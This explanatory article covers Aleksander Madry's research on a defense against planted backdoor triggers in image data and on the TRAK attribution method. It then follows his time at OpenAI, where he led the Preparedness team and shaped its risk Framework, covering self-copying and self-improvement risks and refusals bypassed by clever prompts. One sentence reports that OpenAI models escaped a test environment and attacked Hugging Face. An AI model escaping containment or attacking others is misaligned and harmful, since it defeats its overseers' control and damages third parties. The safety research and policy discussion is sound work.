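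The team tested the defense against eight versions of the attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on images containing the trigger was 11 to 76 percent without the defense and 83 to 85 percent with it. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images by roughly two to three points. An earlier defense by Jin and colleagues was slightly more accurate in six of the eight tests but less dependable, falling to 71 percent in one.

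The key assumption failed at first in one of the eight tests. The attacker had planted so many images that a random half of the data contained more than enough for the attack to work, and one more made no difference. Training on random 30 percent subsets fixed this, but a real defender would not know how many images the attacker had planted. The defense also required training 100,000 networks for each test, so it was a demonstration rather than a practical tool.

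### Making attribution affordable

*TRAK* was the lab's attempt to get results like those of datamodels from a few trained networks. It replaces most of the retraining with a calculation:

1. Treat the trained network as if its output changed in proportion to small changes in its parameters. Each example then has a gradient, a list of how strongly each parameter affects the output on that example.
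2. Compress these lists, which may have millions of entries, to a few thousand numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves how similar any two lists are.
3. Apply a known formula from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for how the output would change without a given training example.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on different random parts of the data.
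5. Shrink all the scores toward zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

For one network, the score of training example i for a test example z is:

> score = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

Here φ(z) and φᵢ are the compressed gradients of the test example and training example i, Φ is the table of gradients for the whole training set, and pᵢ is the network's probability for the correct answer on example i. A training example scores highly if changing the network to fit it would also help with the test example, and if the network does not already fit it well. The middle term reduces the influence of directions that many training examples share.

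Park and colleagues also introduced a standard test, the linear datamodeling score. They trained networks on 100 random halves of the data, used each attribution method to predict which halves would give higher outputs on a test example, and compared the predicted ranking with the actual ranking. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

*TRAK* was nearly as accurate as datamodels on this test and used, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Its accuracy was still modest, at about 0.36 on CIFAR-10 with 100 networks. Using saved snapshots from only five training runs lowered the score only to 0.33. Older methods of similar speed did considerably worse.

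In one experiment, the team looked for the training passages that had taught particular facts to a language model with 300 million parameters. An ordinary text search was much better than *TRAK* at finding passages that stated those facts. But when the team removed the passages that *TRAK* picked and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 34 percent. Accuracy fell by 10 percent when they instead removed the passages found by text search, and by 12 percent when they removed the passages that actually stated the facts.

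Park and colleagues suggest that models may combine several passages or learn from how sentences are built. For example, a model might work out that a person from Korea is Korean after reading that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. A search engine can therefore find text that supports an answer, but it can't identify the text that caused the model to give that answer.

Later work is much more accurate than *TRAK*. *MAGIC* (2025) reports scores near 1.0 for predicting the effect of removing a random 1 percent of the training data, where the methods it was compared with often scored below 0.4. *TRAK*'s 0.36 is not directly comparable because it was for removing half of the data. *MAGIC* also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, noticeably so by 20 percent, because it assumes that the effects of individual examples add together. That assumption is nearly exact for small changes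 to the training set but fails for large ones.

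## What did Madry do at OpenAI?

Madry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models, and led it for about nine months. He then worked on AI reasoning for nearly two years and left in May 2026. In October 2026 a newspaper reported that he was returning.

Madry joined OpenAI in 2023, reportedly in May, while on leave from MIT. If the three-year grant began when it was awarded in February 2021, it had about nine months left when he joined. The money went to MIT, so it presumably didn't fund his work at OpenAI. In July 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, he was still on leave from his roles as director of MIT's Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of its AI Policy Forum.

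OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023 and published its first Preparedness Framework on December 18.

### The first Preparedness Framework

The Framework set out when OpenAI would consider a model too dangerous to release, or even to develop further. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a catastrophic risk is one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. The team tracked four categories of risk:

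- cybersecurity, meaning help with breaking into or disrupting computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do;
- model autonomy, which includes a model copying itself, gathering resources or improving itself.

In each category, a model could score low, medium, high or critical. The table shows the levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and what OpenAI could do with a model at each level.

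| Level | What the model can do | Release? | Develop further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Help about as much as a textbook or search engine | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Meaningfully help experts create a known threat | Yes | Yes |
| High | Help anyone with basic training create a threat, or enable an expert to develop a new one | No | Yes |
| Critical | Help anyone at all create a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without people | No | No |

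These limits applied to the score after safeguards. For example, a model that could coach a biology undergraduate through making a weapon would score high. OpenAI could train it to refuse such requests, or offer it only to trusted customers, and then test it again. If the score fell to medium, the company could release the model. A high score before safeguards still required tighter security, because someone who stole the model could get around the safeguards. A high score in any one category after safeguards was enough to block a release.

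Many of the sample tests measured how much a model adds to what people can already do. In one, biologists with doctorates write instructions for producing a dangerous biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. The difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. OpenAI promised to run its tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It also called its own thresholds "speculative".

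Madry's team could measure risks and warn about them, but it could not stop a release. It sent a monthly report to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which made recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. Leadership then decided, and could act without the advisory group, but the board could overrule its decisions.

### The move to reasoning research

In May 2024, OpenAI put Madry on its new Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board. Two months later, it took him off Preparedness. The Information first reported that OpenAI had removed him, calling him "a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman" in its headline, and CNBC's sources also said the company had removed him. A person who had seen the internal announcement told The Information that his new job did not appear to be nearly as prominent.

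OpenAI told staff that the move would give Madry a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning, which is how models work through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that Madry was working on a new and very important research project. He also said that two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, were taking over Preparedness "as part of unifying our safety work", as Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. OpenAI told CNBC that Madry would still do core safety work. Madry did not immediately respond to Reuters.

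In both accounts, Madry lost the team and moved to research, but they differ on whether this was a demotion. The importance of the new project does not explain why he had to give up the team, although reasoning was certainly important to OpenAI. The company said in 2025 that advances in reasoning were allowing it to develop and release better models more often than ever.

The timing made the move look worse. In May, OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than a week after Madry's reassignment, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI was meeting its safety commitments. The letter probably did not prompt the decision, which came first.

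An anonymous former senior employee later told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry's reassignment was particularly alarming. The former employee said Madry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role" who had any power.

### The 2025 revision

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela gave up Preparedness around March 2025 to become, as he put it, an "intern" on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Researcher Tejal Patwardhan had been managing the Preparedness team's daily work. OpenAI said several teams now shared the preparedness work and the Safety Advisory Group was in charge of governance. Zico Kolter, whose robustness research Open Philanthropy had funded in the same period as Madry's, joined OpenAI's board and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024.

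OpenAI published the second version of the Framework on April 15, 2025. Candela had been closely involved in preparing it, and Madry had by then been off the team for nine months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, high and critical. The company dropped "low" and "medium" because they had made no difference in practice. It also cut the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a category now had to involve a severe harm that was plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable.

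Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI moved it to its usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological threats on a list for further research, partly because outsiders cannot study them fully without classified information. It split model autonomy into parts and tracked only self-improvement. A model reaches the high level of self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

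The rules for release also changed. In 2023, safeguards had to bring a model's score down to medium. The new version requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and leadership then decides on release. The change makes sense if a safeguard reduces the risk without making the model less capable, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether OpenAI has kept to the rule. For critical models, the company promised to halt development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

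OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

### Departure, a disputed disbanding and a return

Madry announced on May 21, 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI for a new venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which summarizes a report in The Verge. The summary says he moved to reasoning "last summer", which would mean 2025, but CNBC reported the move as it happened in July 2024, and Fortune (2025) also dates it to 2024. Some other summaries say he led Preparedness for nearly three years, which is roughly his whole time at OpenAI.

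In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a new head of the preparedness team he had founded. In July 2026, its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain is very probably a former member of Madry's lab.

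As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now divide the work by subject. The three subjects OpenAI named are also the three categories in its 2025 Framework, so the testing may have changed little. Constantin's concern is that no single team now sees all the risks together, as Madry's team did when it compiled its monthly reports. Jain may now fill that role. OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams in April 2025, so the July 2026 changes may have been only the latest step.

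On October 23, 2026, La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026) reported that Madry was returning to OpenAI to work alongside Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, with whom he had served on the Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The Argentine newspaper linked his return to growing concern about the progress of AI, which suggests that safety will be part of the job. His exact title and duties are unclear, and he will not necessarily run Preparedness again. He had led one of several safety teams, although the headline calls him a former head of safety.

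### What carried over from MIT

The clearest similarity between Madry's research and the Preparedness Framework is the search for the worst case. His 2017 formula has an attacker look for the change to an image that does the most damage. In the 2023 Framework, OpenAI promised to look for the way of using a model that brings out the most dangerous ability, which it called the "worst known case". Although OpenAI did not write this as a formula, it could look like this:

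> measured danger = max over m ∈ M of C(m)

M is the set of methods the testers try, such as carefully written prompts or extra training on the dangerous task. C(m) is how well the model performs that task when they use method m.

For example, a model might complete 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks when simply asked, 20 percent with a carefully written prompt, and 45 percent after extra training on hacking. The result that matters is 45 percent, not the average of the three, because a determined attacker might get that far.

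Both kinds of search can also miss the worst case. PGD might overlook a more damaging change to an image, and testers a better way to use a model. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2025, writing that it treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The same problem arises in one of the 2023 Framework's hypothetical scenarios, where the team discovers a much better way of prompting and has to raise its forecast of a future model's hacking ability to critical.

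In 2023, OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models with extra training for particular kinds of misuse. The 2025 revision mentions extra training only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's parameters, though it still requires testers to use the most capable settings, the best available tools and a model that almost never refuses. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

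One argument for the narrower test is that an attacker who can only send messages to a model cannot retrain it. Robustness researchers likewise decide what an attacker can do before they test a defense. But the narrower test could understate the danger if someone steals the model or finds a prompt that works as well as extra training.

The comparison is imperfect because M has no clear boundary, unlike the set of allowed changes to an image, and success at a sample of hacking tasks is only a rough measure of the harm a model could do. The search also serves a different purpose. Adversarial training uses the worst cases to improve the model, whereas OpenAI uses them under the Framework to determine which safeguards it needs and whether it can proceed.

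Adversarial robustness matters more directly when OpenAI tests its safeguards. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon offers little protection if a cleverly worded request gets around it. The 2025 Framework lists robustness to such requests among the claims OpenAI might make about its safeguards. Rando and colleagues found barely any worst-case progress on this problem in language models, so OpenAI would be unwise to rely on refusals alone. The Framework's other options are monitoring users and limiting who can use a model.

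The lab's work on data attribution has no obvious counterpart at OpenAI. The 2023 Framework includes removing material from the training data as a possible safeguard. Attribution could in principle help decide what to remove, but OpenAI did not mention attribution.

It is hard to tell how much of the Framework came from Madry, since it is an unsigned company document. Testing against the strongest available attack is also normal practice in computer security, and OpenAI credited other organizations with having already published Responsible Scaling Policies, which similarly tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Madry's background made him a natural choice to lead this work, but OpenAI might well have adopted worst-case testing without him.
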